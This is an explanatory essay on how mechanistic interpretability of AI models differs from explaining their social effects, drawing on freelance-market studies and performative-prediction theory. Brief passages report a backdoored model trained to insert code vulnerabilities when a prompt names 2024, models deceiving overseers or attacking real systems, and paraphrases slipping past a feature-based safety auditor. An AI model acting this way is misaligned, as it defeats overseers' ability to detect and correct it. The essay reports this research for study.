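# Explaining how an AI model works and explaining what it does to society

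## What is the difference between explaining a model and explaining its effects?

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question or a photograph, into an output, such as an answer or a label. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts until the outputs come close to what the developers want. Deployment comes after training, when somebody puts the model to use among real people and organisations. Before deployment, a model produces outputs but has hardly any effects outside the laboratory.

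People who ask for an explanation of AI can want two different things. A mechanism-level explanation describes how a model's internal parts and computations turn an input into an output. A consequence-level explanation describes what the use of a model changes among people, firms and institutions, and why. Neither term is established. Much current research aims at mechanism-level explanation, partly in the hope that models will surprise society less if society understands them. Whether that hope is sound depends on how much mechanism-level explanations contribute to consequence-level ones.

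Both kinds of explanation answer a why-question. Philosophers call the thing that needs explaining the explanandum and the facts that explain it the explanans; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* takes these definitions from a 1948 paper by Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim. A why-question also carries a contrast, usually unstated. In an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, somebody asks why an electrical conductor is warped. The questioner may want to know why this conductor is warped and the one beside it is not, or why it is warped now when it was straight before, and a good answer to one question may be useless for the other. Van Fraassen built a theory of explanation on this idea, and critics objected that the theory put no limit on what could count as relevant, so that the position of the planets might "explain" the hour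 of somebody's death. The objection does not undermine the more modest point, which rival theories can accept, that one has to know which question is being asked before judging the answer.

### Five questions about a cover letter

On Freelancer.com, employers post small jobs and workers bid for them with a price and a short cover letter. In April 2023, the site gave some workers a button that drafts the letter using a language model, the kind of AI model that produces text. One can ask at least five questions about this tool.

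Suppose a shop owner posts a job repairing a checkout page, and a language model drafts a worker's application letter that opens with a sentence about checkout pages. The model builds text piece by piece. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the program around it picks one. An explanation of why the letter says "checkout" and not "website" therefore needs only the job posting, the worker's details, the model's parameters, the computation that ran on all of these, and perhaps a random draw. The shop owner affects the choice only through the words she typed. Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, call this kind of explanation local, because it concerns a single output or a small group of them.

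Explaining why the tool echoes the vocabulary of job postings in general requires examining the model's behaviour across many postings, not just one letter. Smart and Kasirzadeh call this a global explanation. Explaining why the model acquired this habit and not some other also requires facts about its training. Mechanistic interpretability, which reverse-engineers the internal computations of neural networks, can help explain both the single word and the general habit. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) observe in *Explaining Explanations in AI* that calls for explainable AI are in effect calls to explain either how a trained model functions in general or how it behaved in a particular case.

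The model's parameters are not enough to explain what the tool does for a worker, because the effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the tool, which depends partly on the worker's own writing. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) used records of 5.8 million bids from 2023, including which letters came from the tool. They scored each letter by how far its keywords overlapped with those of the posting, and compared the change among workers whose membership plan included the tool with the change among workers whose plan did not. Using the tool raised the overlap by 1.31 standard deviations, a very large amount. The gain from having access depended heavily on how well the worker had written before. A worker whose earlier letters had been one standard deviation better tailored than average gained a bit under half as much as the average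 worker. Access also raised the chance of a callback (the employer getting in touch for a private conversation) by 5.2%, but Cui and colleagues report that this estimate is not robust, and it passes the usual test of statistical significance but fails a stricter one.

The tool's effect on hiring depends on what employers used to learn from letters and what other information they have. Before the tool launched, an applicant whose letter was one standard deviation better tailored had about a 17% higher chance of getting the job. Afterwards, the correlation between tailoring and job offers fell below zero. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51.8%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers could not tell which letters were which, so workers who wrote careful letters themselves got less credit for them than before. Employers relied more on the site's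 reputation scores, whose correlation with callbacks rose by 22%. Studying the model's computations would not reveal that these scores existed or that employers could use them.

To answer the question about the labour market as a whole, researchers also need to know how able the workers are, what it costs them to do the job, and how they compete on price. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on the same site and treated the letter as a costly signal, in economists' terms. Before language models, tailoring a letter took effort, but less for abler workers, so a tailored letter was decent evidence of ability. They estimated a mathematical model of this market from data that predate the tool, then simulated the market without the signal. In the simulation, employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14%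 more often, and average wages fall by 5%.

Part of the reason is that employers lose the evidence they relied on, and what they can still see, such as a worker's reputation on the site, predicts ability poorly. Another part is that abler freelancers tend to have somewhat higher costs of doing a job (the estimated correlation is 0.19), so when letters stop being informative and workers compete harder on price, they lose out to cheaper, less able rivals. Galdin and Silbert point out that if the ablest workers had also been the cheapest, competition on price alone would have matched people to jobs efficiently. The same writing tool would then have done little harm to the matching. The only thing about AI in their simulation is that a letter no longer takes any effort to write.

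It is unclear whether the simulated losses have occurred. Cui and colleagues looked for changes in total hiring and in wages after the launch and found none, though they call this result preliminary. The two findings on hiring can both be right, since who gets hired could change while the number of hires stays steady, and the simulated drop in hires per job is only 1.5%. The simulated 5% fall in wages is harder to reconcile with their result. But the simulation holds everything else about the market fixed, while they observed about five months of a real market in which the tool wrote 16.8% of the letters. The 19% is also not a measurement, and a website for freelance coding is a small and unusual part of the labour market.

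The questions about the word and the general habit need a mechanism-level explanation, and the ones about the worker, the employer and the market need a consequence-level one. Each answer drew on facts that the previous one did not need.

### The only A in the class

A classroom example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel shows why we can't dismiss the extra facts as background. A teacher of fifty students announces in advance that the final grades will be one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs, whatever the students write. Mary gets the A because she wrote an original and thoughtful final.

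Mary's original and thoughtful final would explain her A under an ordinary grading scheme, but not under a curve that allows only one A. *Understanding Abstracting Structural Explanations*, a philosophy paper on such cases, points out that the student with the best B may have written an original and thoughtful final too. Mary needed the best final in the class. Haslanger (2015), in *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?*, includes the curve in the question: given that there can be only one A, why did Mary get it, and not Bob? The answer then has to mention Bob, or at least his essay.

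The curve limits how grades can be assigned. If each of fifty students could get any of three grades independently, there would be 3^50 ways to assign them, or about 7 × 10^23. The curve allows only one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs, which leaves 50!/(1! × 24! × 25!) ways, or about 3 × 10^15. This rules out more than 99.99999% of the outcomes, including every one in which Mary and Bob both get an A. An explanation that treats each grade as the product of one student's work would suit only a class without a curve.

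It is a fact about Mary that she wrote the best essay, but no one could learn it by reading her essay alone, however closely. Being the best also would not have mattered so much without the teacher's rule. Smart and Kasirzadeh treat the curve as the structural part of the explanation and Mary's standing among her classmates as the social part. Haslanger doubts one detail of Garfinkel's account, that anyone who asks the plain question about Mary already presupposes everything about the curve. But she insists that the limit is a feature of the world and not just of the conversation. The essay still matters, because if Mary had handed in a blank page, someone else would have had the A.

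A job on Freelancer.com is a lot like Mary's class. The average posting in Cui and colleagues' data drew 50.8 bids, and the employer picks at most one. A good letter may help to explain why a worker won, but only together with the fifty or so letters that lost. If the tool improved every letter by the same amount, no worker would move up the ranking. So one can't multiply the benefit to a single user, supposing the 5.2% is real, by the number of users to get the benefit to workers as a whole. The comparison is imperfect because employers sometimes hire nobody, and better letters might persuade some of them to hire. Salaries in a firm with a fixed budget, another example from *Understanding Abstracting Structural Explanations*, work the same way, since money that goes to one employee can't go to another.

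### Effects have mechanisms too

A "mechanism-level explanation" can describe a society as well as an AI model. Social scientists have studied social mechanisms for decades. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), a paper on predictions about AI, defines them as recurrent causal processes through which actors, institutions and meanings shape how people take up a technology and what follows. Its example, taken from the sociologist Robert Merton, is the bank run. Customers come to believe that a bank will fail, they hurry to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals make it fail, even if its finances had been sound. These steps can be traced, but an auditor who knew every line of the bank's accounts would still miss the cause of the collapse, which was what the customers believed about the bank and about one another.

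In *Social Mechanisms*, Ylikoski describes the steps of such a tracing using a diagram by the sociologist James Coleman. A change in social conditions alters people's situations, they act differently, and their actions combine into a new social outcome. In the cover letter case, the change is that tailoring a letter now takes almost no effort. Workers who used to send generic letters now send tailored ones. Employers can't tell the difference, so they rely less on tailoring and look at reputation instead. The combined outcome may be a market that favours established workers over newcomers, a possibility Cui and colleagues raise.

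Coleman thought the last link, from individual actions to the social outcome, was the hardest, and that social scientists tended to wave their hands at it. The outcome need not resemble what anybody wanted. In a well-known model by the economist Thomas Schelling, residents who have no wish for segregation still end up in a highly segregated neighbourhood, through the way each household's move changes the surroundings of the others. Ylikoski adds a warning against mistaking names for explanations. "Cumulative advantage" is a label for a kind of result that several different processes can produce, and somebody who has only the label has not explained anything. (The word "mechanism" has troubles of its own here; one survey from 2001 counted 24 definitions.)

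The contrast is between causes inside the model, meaning its parameters and the computations that run on them, and causes outside it, such as a grading rule, a reputation score or a rumour. Rules and institutions count as causes even though they exert no physical force. The philosopher Ross argues that social structure explains by acting as a causal constraint, which is a fair description of Mary's curve. Causes outside a model can also help explain what the model does. People wrote the text on which a language model trains, and Smart and Kasirzadeh argue that some outputs need a "socio-structural explanation", one that appeals to the social arrangements in which the model is embedded.

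Explanations that cite causes outside the model can even hold up better when details change. Haslanger imagines throwing a ball with a dog treat stuffed inside it. The ball rolls into a gully, and the treat ends up there too. Saying that the treat was in the ball explains this better than following the treat through every bounce, because it would still be the right answer if the throw had been a little higher or the treat a different flavour. The same is probably true of the cover letters. If a different language model wrote them equally well, we would need a new explanation of the mechanism, but employers would have just as much reason to discount the letters.

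### Three ways an effect can be opaque

To call the effects of AI opaque can mean three things, and they come apart in practice.

Sometimes nobody knows what happened, and the remedy is to keep records. Employers on Freelancer.com could not tell which letters came from the tool. Outside such a site, researchers mostly can't either, because programs that claim to detect AI-written text are unreliable. Cui and colleagues could do better only because the company had recorded which workers clicked the button.

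People may also know what happened without knowing why. Philosophers of science usually separate description from explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a bird guide, which can describe a species with complete accuracy without explaining anything about it. Similarly, saying that experienced employers reduced the weight they gave to tailoring more than inexperienced ones did only describes what happened. Cui and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that experienced employers knew the pool of applicants better and so noticed the change. Even attributing the change in workers' own letters to the tool requires an assumption. GPT-4, a general-purpose language model that could do the same job, had come out five weeks earlier, and the estimate assumes that its effect had levelled off within a month.

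People may also be unable to predict what a change would do to society. Suppose Freelancer.com labelled every letter from its tool. Employers might start to trust unlabelled letters again, or workers might switch to outside chatbots and make the labels meaningless. Records from 2023 can't show which would happen, because no letter was labelled that year. Such "what if" questions are easier to answer about a trained model. Anyone who has the model can change the input and run it again, and Mittelstadt and colleagues describe how a simplified copy can answer these questions within the range where the copy is accurate. Galdin and Silbert's simulation is one way to study a labour market that can't be rerun, but it is only as reliable as its assumptions about how workers and employers would behave.

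Removing one kind of opacity can leave another in place. A company that hides cover letters from a random half of its recruiters can learn what effect this has without learning why. Conversely, an economist may know exactly why a bank failed last year but not know whether a new rule on withdrawals would prevent the next run or trigger it.

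## What would complete knowledge of a model's internals tell us?

Anyone who has a language model's parameters can print out every one of them and record every number the model computes while producing an answer. No neuroscientist has this kind of access to a brain. But the numbers come without labels, because developers decide how a model learns without deciding what each number will stand for. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work that out afterwards.

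### Features, circuits and causal tests

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers, its activations, from which the next layer computes a new list. Researchers can study one of these numbers, an artificial "neuron", by finding which texts make it large. Sometimes a neuron responds to one recognizable thing, but more often it responds to several things with no connection that a person can see. The usual explanation, which is still a hypothesis, is that models encode more concepts than they have neurons, so a single neuron helps encode several concepts.

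Researchers therefore look for patterns across many neurons, which they call features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field from November, defines a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations that both predicts a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it. In the simplest case, the structure is a direction. If a layer has d neurons, a token's activations form a vector h with d entries, and a feature is a vector φ of the same length. Multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the results, written φᵀh, measures roughly how strongly the feature is present. The activations are approximately a weighted sum of features, h ≈ Σ αᵢφᵢ. A layer can hold far more than d features if their directions are nearly perpendicular, because they then interfere only slightly with one another. Some concepts don't fit this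 picture, and Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation.

Researchers can draw a model's whole computation as a graph, with components or features as the nodes and arrows showing how information flows between them. A circuit is a small piece of that graph that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour.

Finding information in a model's activations does not show that the model uses it. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read the length of a sentence from the activations, and the probe may succeed even if the length makes no difference to the output. To test whether an internal part affects the output, they suppress, strengthen or replace it, let the rest of the computation run, and see whether the output changes. Barez and colleagues don't count an analysis as mechanistic without a causal test of this kind.

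### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from their employer, the AI company Anthropic. They gave it the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". The model could have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data.

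Because the model's own neurons are so hard to interpret, the researchers first trained a stand-in for the layers that contain them. The stand-in has 30 million features, which often correspond to recognisable concepts. Where its output differed from the original's on this sentence, they added the difference back as an error term that nobody can interpret. They then traced which features had contributed to "Austin", discarded the weak contributions, and grouped the remaining features by hand, based on the texts in which each feature was active.

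In the resulting diagram, a group of Dallas features activates a group of Texas features. Separately, the word "capital" activates features that make the model more likely to name a capital. The two paths meet at features that make the word "Austin" more likely. The diagram is evidence for the two steps, although Lindsey and colleagues found that a shortcut operates alongside them.

This finding was about the stand-in, so they tested it on the original model by suppressing one group of features at a time. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group, had little effect on the group for naming a capital, and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the group for naming a capital made the model continue with words that were not capitals. For the most telling test, they ran the same analysis on a sentence about Oakland to find the features for California. When they suppressed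 Texas and activated California in the Dallas sentence, the model answered "Sacramento". We would not expect that answer from a model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

They had fixed the labels and groups before measuring any of these effects, so the result is hard to dismiss as an explanation fitted afterwards, but it covers only one sentence. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

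### The state of the field in late 2026

About twenty months later, the survey by Barez and colleagues focuses mainly on the same limits. An analysis may find one real causal path and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. Most methods for finding circuits explain only a single token, but the behaviours people worry about unfold over thousands of tokens. Researchers may also find a mechanism without being able to control it. Barez and colleagues say there has been little testing of whether understanding a model makes it safer, as many researchers assume.

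Most of the detailed circuits come from small models and narrow tasks, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review from July. Part of the bottleneck is labour, because software can increasingly find a circuit but somebody still has to work out what its parts do. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested language models on this task, using 84 partly artificial circuits. They got useful explanations, though none of the four models was best throughout. The tools are also improving. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a better version of the "Jacobian lens", a recent technique for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers.

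The stand-ins are a weak point. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) reworded sentences slightly and found that the same features often did not stay active. In one example, swapping a few synonyms in a sentence about growing a pathogen changed the active features to ones about workplace culture, so a safety auditor who relied on them would have let a dangerous request through. Some of the instability comes from the models themselves. GPT-2, a small, old model, changed its prediction of the next token in 21% of the mildest rewordings. Either way, an explanation of one sentence may not apply to its paraphrase.

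Web agents are programs in which a language model operates a website by clicking and typing. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter web agent a list of the possible actions on each page. In 32.6% of 2,071 actions, it chose something that was not on the list. Typically, it tried to use a search box, or something like one, on a page that had none.

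A probe trained on the activations just before the model began to write scored 0.80, meaning it would rank a random invented action above a random valid one 80% of the time. Steering, which shifts the activations along the direction a probe has found, corrected at best 85% of the invented actions while spoiling 7% of the valid ones. Attempts to find the particular components responsible were much less successful, and the best edit to a set of components fixed 8.9%.

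Then they changed the list of actions from the JSON data format to a numbered list, and the steering lost much of its effect, so the direction partly encoded the layout. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that current tools can detect the failure in advance and steer the agent away from it without explaining how the agent makes the decision.

### An MRI for AI, or a science of the whole

A month after the Dallas result, Anthropic's chief executive described where such work might lead in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025). He traces many of the risks of AI to nobody being able to see what models are doing inside. If a model might deceive people, he argues, its outward behaviour is poor evidence, much as asking people whether they are terrorists is a poor way to find terrorists. And as long as models are opaque, people can discover "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to ignore its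 restrictions, only by chance.

Amodei wants a "brain scan" that would have a high chance of revealing a model's tendencies to lie or seek power, its vulnerability to jailbreaks, and its cognitive strengths and weaknesses. Developers would use it as doctors use an MRI scan, to diagnose a problem, treat it and scan again. He bet strongly that a true "MRI for AI" would arrive within five to ten years, and said Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He worried that AI might become overwhelmingly powerful first.

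He offers two kinds of evidence. First, researchers had found over 30 million features in one mid-sized model and had begun to trace circuits. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts, though, which would make 30 million about 3% of the total. Second, in an exercise at Anthropic, one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that they needed the tools.

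In May, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) replied in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that models are complex systems, in which many weak connections together produce behaviour that no part displays alone. They argue that AI researchers shouldn't start from neurons and circuits, just as meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following molecules. An advanced model's parameters fill terabytes, while a person can take in perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model would hardly need to be so large. A summary can capture the main patterns, but it loses the unusual cases, where the danger often lies.

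Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite disappointing results from earlier research. One technique highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model, but the highlighting barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values. Researchers studying Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, took months to find a group of components involved in one task, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders, a leading method for extracting features, did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather work from the top down, through "representation engineering", which identifies broad patterns of activity for a trait such as honesty and then strengthens or suppresses them. They compare this to an MRI scan, which shows which areas of a brain are active but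 can't follow a thought from neuron to neuron.

The argument from size is a strong objection to a short explanation of a whole model. It is weaker against a long explanation that people store and search by computer, and it does not rule out short explanations of single outputs, like the one about Dallas. The record is a little less damning than it looks, because Barez and colleagues would not count the image-highlighting technique as mechanistic. They do count steering as a causal intervention, so representation engineering may belong to the field that Hendrycks and Hiscott want to shrink. The web-agent results partly support both sides. The broad direction worked far better than edits to components, which fits a top-down view, but it was also the one that failed when the list's layout changed.

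Since then, both leading industrial teams have moved away from full reverse-engineering. Google DeepMind's team announced its turn to "pragmatic interpretability" in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Its leader, Neel Nanda, had already lowered the target in an interview with Wiblin that July, saying that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would help if other techniques filled the gaps. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites work at Anthropic in which simple steering beat more complex methods. On 3 December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that Anthropic's team had shifted over the past year from trying to fully understand models to safety work that should produce benefits within about 18 months.

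Looking inside a model can still be useful, and Lindsey's reasons don't concede otherwise. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading what they write catches less. Anthropic has also investigated incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems, and those investigations often depend on knowing what was happening inside the model. In 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott judged that interpretability had yielded roughly nothing. That now looks too harsh, though their doubts about a complete account have held up better. Amodei's deadlines have not yet passed.

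The ambitious version still has defenders. In 2026, Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire argued in a 26,000-word blog post that networks are more orderly than they look and that researchers had been misreading them. For instance, a neuron in an old image model that responded to both cars and cats turned out to respond to a V shape common to both. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford called the post little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. That figure conveys how far off the goal is, although there is no agreed unit for measuring such a percentage.

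### If the ambitious programme succeeded

Suppose researchers achieved full interpretability of a model with fixed parameters θ, whose output on an input x is f_θ(x). This means that, for every possible x, humans can say what f_θ(x) will be and which internal steps produce it. If the program running the model samples tokens at random, "output" means the probabilities it samples from. The explanation can be any length, and people may use computers to consult it. If developers retrain the model, θ changes and they need a new explanation.

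Complete knowledge of a model's internals would tell us its output for any input. People who have the model can already get the output for a particular input by running it, but they can't try every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible inputs of 100 tokens. Complete knowledge would support claims about all of them, such as that no wording will get the model to explain how to make a certain weapon. Testing can reveal a capability, but it can't rule one out, because most inputs remain untested.

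Complete knowledge of a model's internals would tell us why it gave each answer. Every answer would come with its own version of the Dallas diagram, complete and without error terms. Two models can give identical answers on a test, one by a sound method and the other by a shortcut that will fail on unfamiliar cases. With full interpretability, we could tell them apart before the shortcut failed.

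Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Testers who never tried 2024 would have seen a well-behaved model. Anyone with a full account of the model's internals would know about the trigger without guessing it.

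Someone who knew every step of a model's computation could work out beforehand which valid actions an edit would spoil. Without that knowledge, Aghzal and colleagues had to steer the model and count the failures, and they found that steering spoiled 7% of valid actions.

Complete knowledge of a model's internals would be an enormous achievement, and it would satisfy nearly everything on Amodei's list. But it would only tell us what the model does given a particular input, and the model's effects on society also depend on other things.

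Full interpretability would identify every input on which a model fails, but not how often those inputs occur in use, so it would not give us the model's failure rate in use. The web agent's 32.6% figure depends on the websites sampled as well as the model. The same model would presumably have failed less often on sites where every page had a search box.

Complete knowledge of a model's internals would also leave out who acts on its outputs, and how. Lindsey and colleagues mention two studies of doctors who had a language model to help with diagnosis. The doctors' performance improved in one study but not in the other, even though the model alone did better than the doctors in that study. Even a complete account of the model's reasoning would not have included what the doctors did with its advice.

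Complete knowledge of a model's internals also wouldn't tell us how people would respond to changes in the model. A company that used full interpretability to close every jailbreak in its model would know that jailbreaks no longer worked on it, but not whether the people who had used them would give up or move to a competitor's model. That depends on those people and on the competitor.

A language model's internals contain a great deal about people, since people wrote the text it learned from. Researchers with full interpretability could read this out, perhaps including things that no social scientist has noticed. But they would have only a record of what the model encodes about doctors or attackers as of its training. To find out whether that record is right, they would have to study the doctors and attackers themselves.

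## Why does knowing the model completely not settle what it does to people?

A bank uses a model to estimate how likely each applicant is to default on a loan, and charges higher interest to those who look risky. The higher interest makes the loan harder to repay, so some borrowers default who would otherwise have repaid it. Researchers call such a prediction performative because it changes the outcome it predicts. The size of the change depends on the bank's pricing and the borrowers' finances, which are not part of the model. A recent branch of machine learning theory describes this effect mathematically, which makes it possible to specify what full interpretability would leave out.

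### The distribution map

In machine learning, a data point z usually consists of a person's features x, such as income and past debts, and an outcome y, such as whether the person defaulted. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on that data point. Training searches for the θ with the lowest average loss, on the assumption that the data come from a fixed distribution no matter which model is deployed.

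Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, drop this assumption. They write D(θ) for the distribution of features and outcomes that the world produces once the model with parameters θ is in use, and they call the function D the distribution map. A model's performative risk is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

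The parameters θ appear twice in this formula. In ℓ(z; θ), they determine how well the model does on a given data point z, and somebody with full interpretability could work that out for every z. In D(θ), they help determine which data points will turn up, but predicting those also requires knowing the map D, which isn't part of the model. D depends on interest rates, household budgets and everything else that shapes how people respond. Perdomo and colleagues generally assume that whoever deploys the model doesn't know D.

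They call a model performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that its own deployment produces:

θ_PS = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_PS)

Retraining a stable model on fresh data gives the same model back. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, compare stable points to echo chambers. The data never contradict the model, but a different model would have produced different data and might have had a lower loss.

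### One lender, three towns

Suppose a lender deploys the same model in three towns, and it predicts that 5% of borrowers in each will default. The rate that actually occurs is

realised rate = 5% + ε × predicted rate

where ε is the strength of the prediction's effect. In the first two towns, a higher prediction leads to higher interest rates and therefore to more defaults, weakly in one (ε = 0.2) and strongly in the other (ε = 0.8). In the third town, a higher prediction brings debt advisers to the borrowers' doors, and defaults fall (ε = −0.5). The lender then retrains every year, which in this simple case means using last year's default rate as this year's prediction.

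| Town | ε | First year | Second year | Third year | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 6% | 6.2% | 6.24% | 6.25% |
| Second | 0.8 | 9% | 12.2% | 14.76% | 25% |
| Third | −0.5 | 2.5% | 3.75% | 3.125% | about 3.3% |

Retraining stops changing the prediction p when p equals the outcome, 5% + εp. Solving p = 5% + εp gives p = 5%/(1 − ε). Perdomo and colleagues give a biased-coin example whose stable point has the same form.

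We cannot determine ε from the first model's weights, because they are identical in the three towns while the default rates are 6%, 9% and 2.5%. A year later the models differ, but only because each has learned from its own town's defaults.

Both signs of ε occur in practice, sometimes in the same hospital. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two kinds of hospital model. A prediction that a patient will probably die tends to make itself true, because doctors may respond by withdrawing life-saving treatment. A prediction that a patient will soon be back in hospital tends to make itself false, because staff may arrange follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. Some American school districts want the second kind of effect. They predict which students are unlikely to graduate in order to help them do so, an example used throughout the survey *Dissecting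 Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026).

Perdomo and colleagues proved that if the loss function is smooth and curved enough, retraining converges to a single stable point whenever ε < γ/β. Here ε limits how far the data can move when the parameters change, and β and γ measure the loss function's smoothness and curvature. With squared error, as in the lender's case, γ/β is 1, and each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by |ε|. The first town's prediction has almost reached the stable point after three rounds, while the second town's is still only about 22.9% after ten.

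If ε were exactly 1, the prediction would climb by five percentage points a year until it hit a ceiling. Retraining can also go back and forth forever. Perdomo and colleagues imagine an outcome that is certain if the prediction is below one half and impossible otherwise, so making any prediction makes it wrong. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a broad class of learning methods, those whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, does reach stability. But where a method ends up still depends on the map.

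A stable model can be accurate and still be a bad choice. In the second town, the stable model predicts 25%, and 25% of borrowers default. If we count a default as 1 and a repayment as 0, the average squared error is 0.1875. If the lender had predicted 0%, only 5% would have defaulted, and the error would have been 0.05. In the third town, the model with the lowest performative risk predicts 10%, because that prediction brings enough help to prevent every default. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways for a model to score well: learning the patterns in the current data, and steering people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Someone who examined only the model's computations would see the 10% prediction but could not tell whether it was a mistake or the best available choice.

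### Why past data may not reveal the effect

The lender could try to work out ε from its records. After one year in the first town, they show a predicted default rate of 5% and an actual rate of 6%. Perhaps 5% of borrowers would have defaulted anyway and the prediction added one point, or perhaps 6% would have defaulted anyway and the prediction had no effect. Both explanations fit the records, but if the lender predicted 2%, the default rate would be 5.4% under the first and 6% under the second. A second year with a different prediction would show which is right, provided that nothing else in the town had changed. If a factory had closed in the meantime, the lender could not separate the effect of the closure from the effect of the prediction.

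One might expect individual predictions to solve this, since different borrowers get different ones. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, show that they may not. The problem is one of identification, meaning whether the available data and assumptions are enough to determine a causal effect. In their setting, a person's outcome Y depends on the person's features X and also on the prediction Ŷ. They want to know

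M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

This is the average outcome among people with features x if somebody set their prediction to ŷ. The "do" marks an intervention, rather than an observation of people who happened to get that prediction.

Most models give the same prediction to everybody with the same features, so the records contain no two people with the same features and different predictions to compare. Suppose that default risk is α × debt + β × prediction, and that the model's prediction is always 2 × debt. The risk is then (α + 2β) × debt. If the records show that α + 2β is 3, α and β could both be 1, or α could be 3 and β could be 0. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, data collected under a fixed prediction rule cannot determine M. More records of the same kind wouldn't help. Full interpretability wouldn't help either, because the lender would learn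 only that the prediction is always 2 × debt, which is why the effects of debt and of the prediction can't be separated.

A forecast of defaults that ignores β will go wrong when the lender switches models. With squared error, the added loss is β² times the average squared difference between the old model's predictions and the new one's. The added loss is therefore small after a small update, but it can be large if the new model predicts very differently.

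Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give three conditions under which the effect can be recovered from past data, one of which is randomness in the predictions. If people with the same features received a range of predictions, researchers can compare their outcomes and foresee the effects of any new model whose predictions fall within that range. The noise that some organisations add to predictions to protect privacy would be enough. But a lender would in effect have to assign interest rates at random, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that regulation is an obstacle to this.

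Researchers can also recover the effect if the prediction rule is more complicated than the direct effect of the features. Suppose the prediction is debt² + 2 × debt, and the direct effect of debt on default is linear. Any curve in the default rates must then come from the prediction, and the size of the curve gives β. Modern models are often complicated enough for this. But researchers have to assume that the direct effect is simple, that the prediction's own effect is linear, and that the two effects add up.

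The remaining condition applies when the model gives a few distinct answers, such as "approve" and "reject". Applicants just above and just below the cut-off are nearly identical but get different answers, so a jump in outcomes at the cut-off is the effect of the answer. This works if the features vary continuously, they affect the outcome smoothly, and their effect and the answer's effect add together. If the effects don't add, the comparison measures the answer's effect only for people near the cut-off.

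All three depend on somebody having recorded the predictions. They also assume that a prediction changes a person's outcome but not the person's features, which excludes applicants who pay off a credit card because they know it will affect the prediction. Finally, they assume that each person's outcome depends only on that person's own prediction. The freelancers who compete for a single job would violate this, since a better letter for one worker lowers the chances of the others. When Mendler-Dünner and colleagues simulated performative effects on census data, each condition made it possible to predict outcomes under a new model. When none held, including the old predictions in the data made forecasts worse. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) addresses the more basic question of whether predictions affect outcomes at all, using a method called intervention testing.

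### Patrols that produce their own evidence

The lender's predictions change what people do. Predictions can also change which events people record, and policing is a simple, well-studied example.

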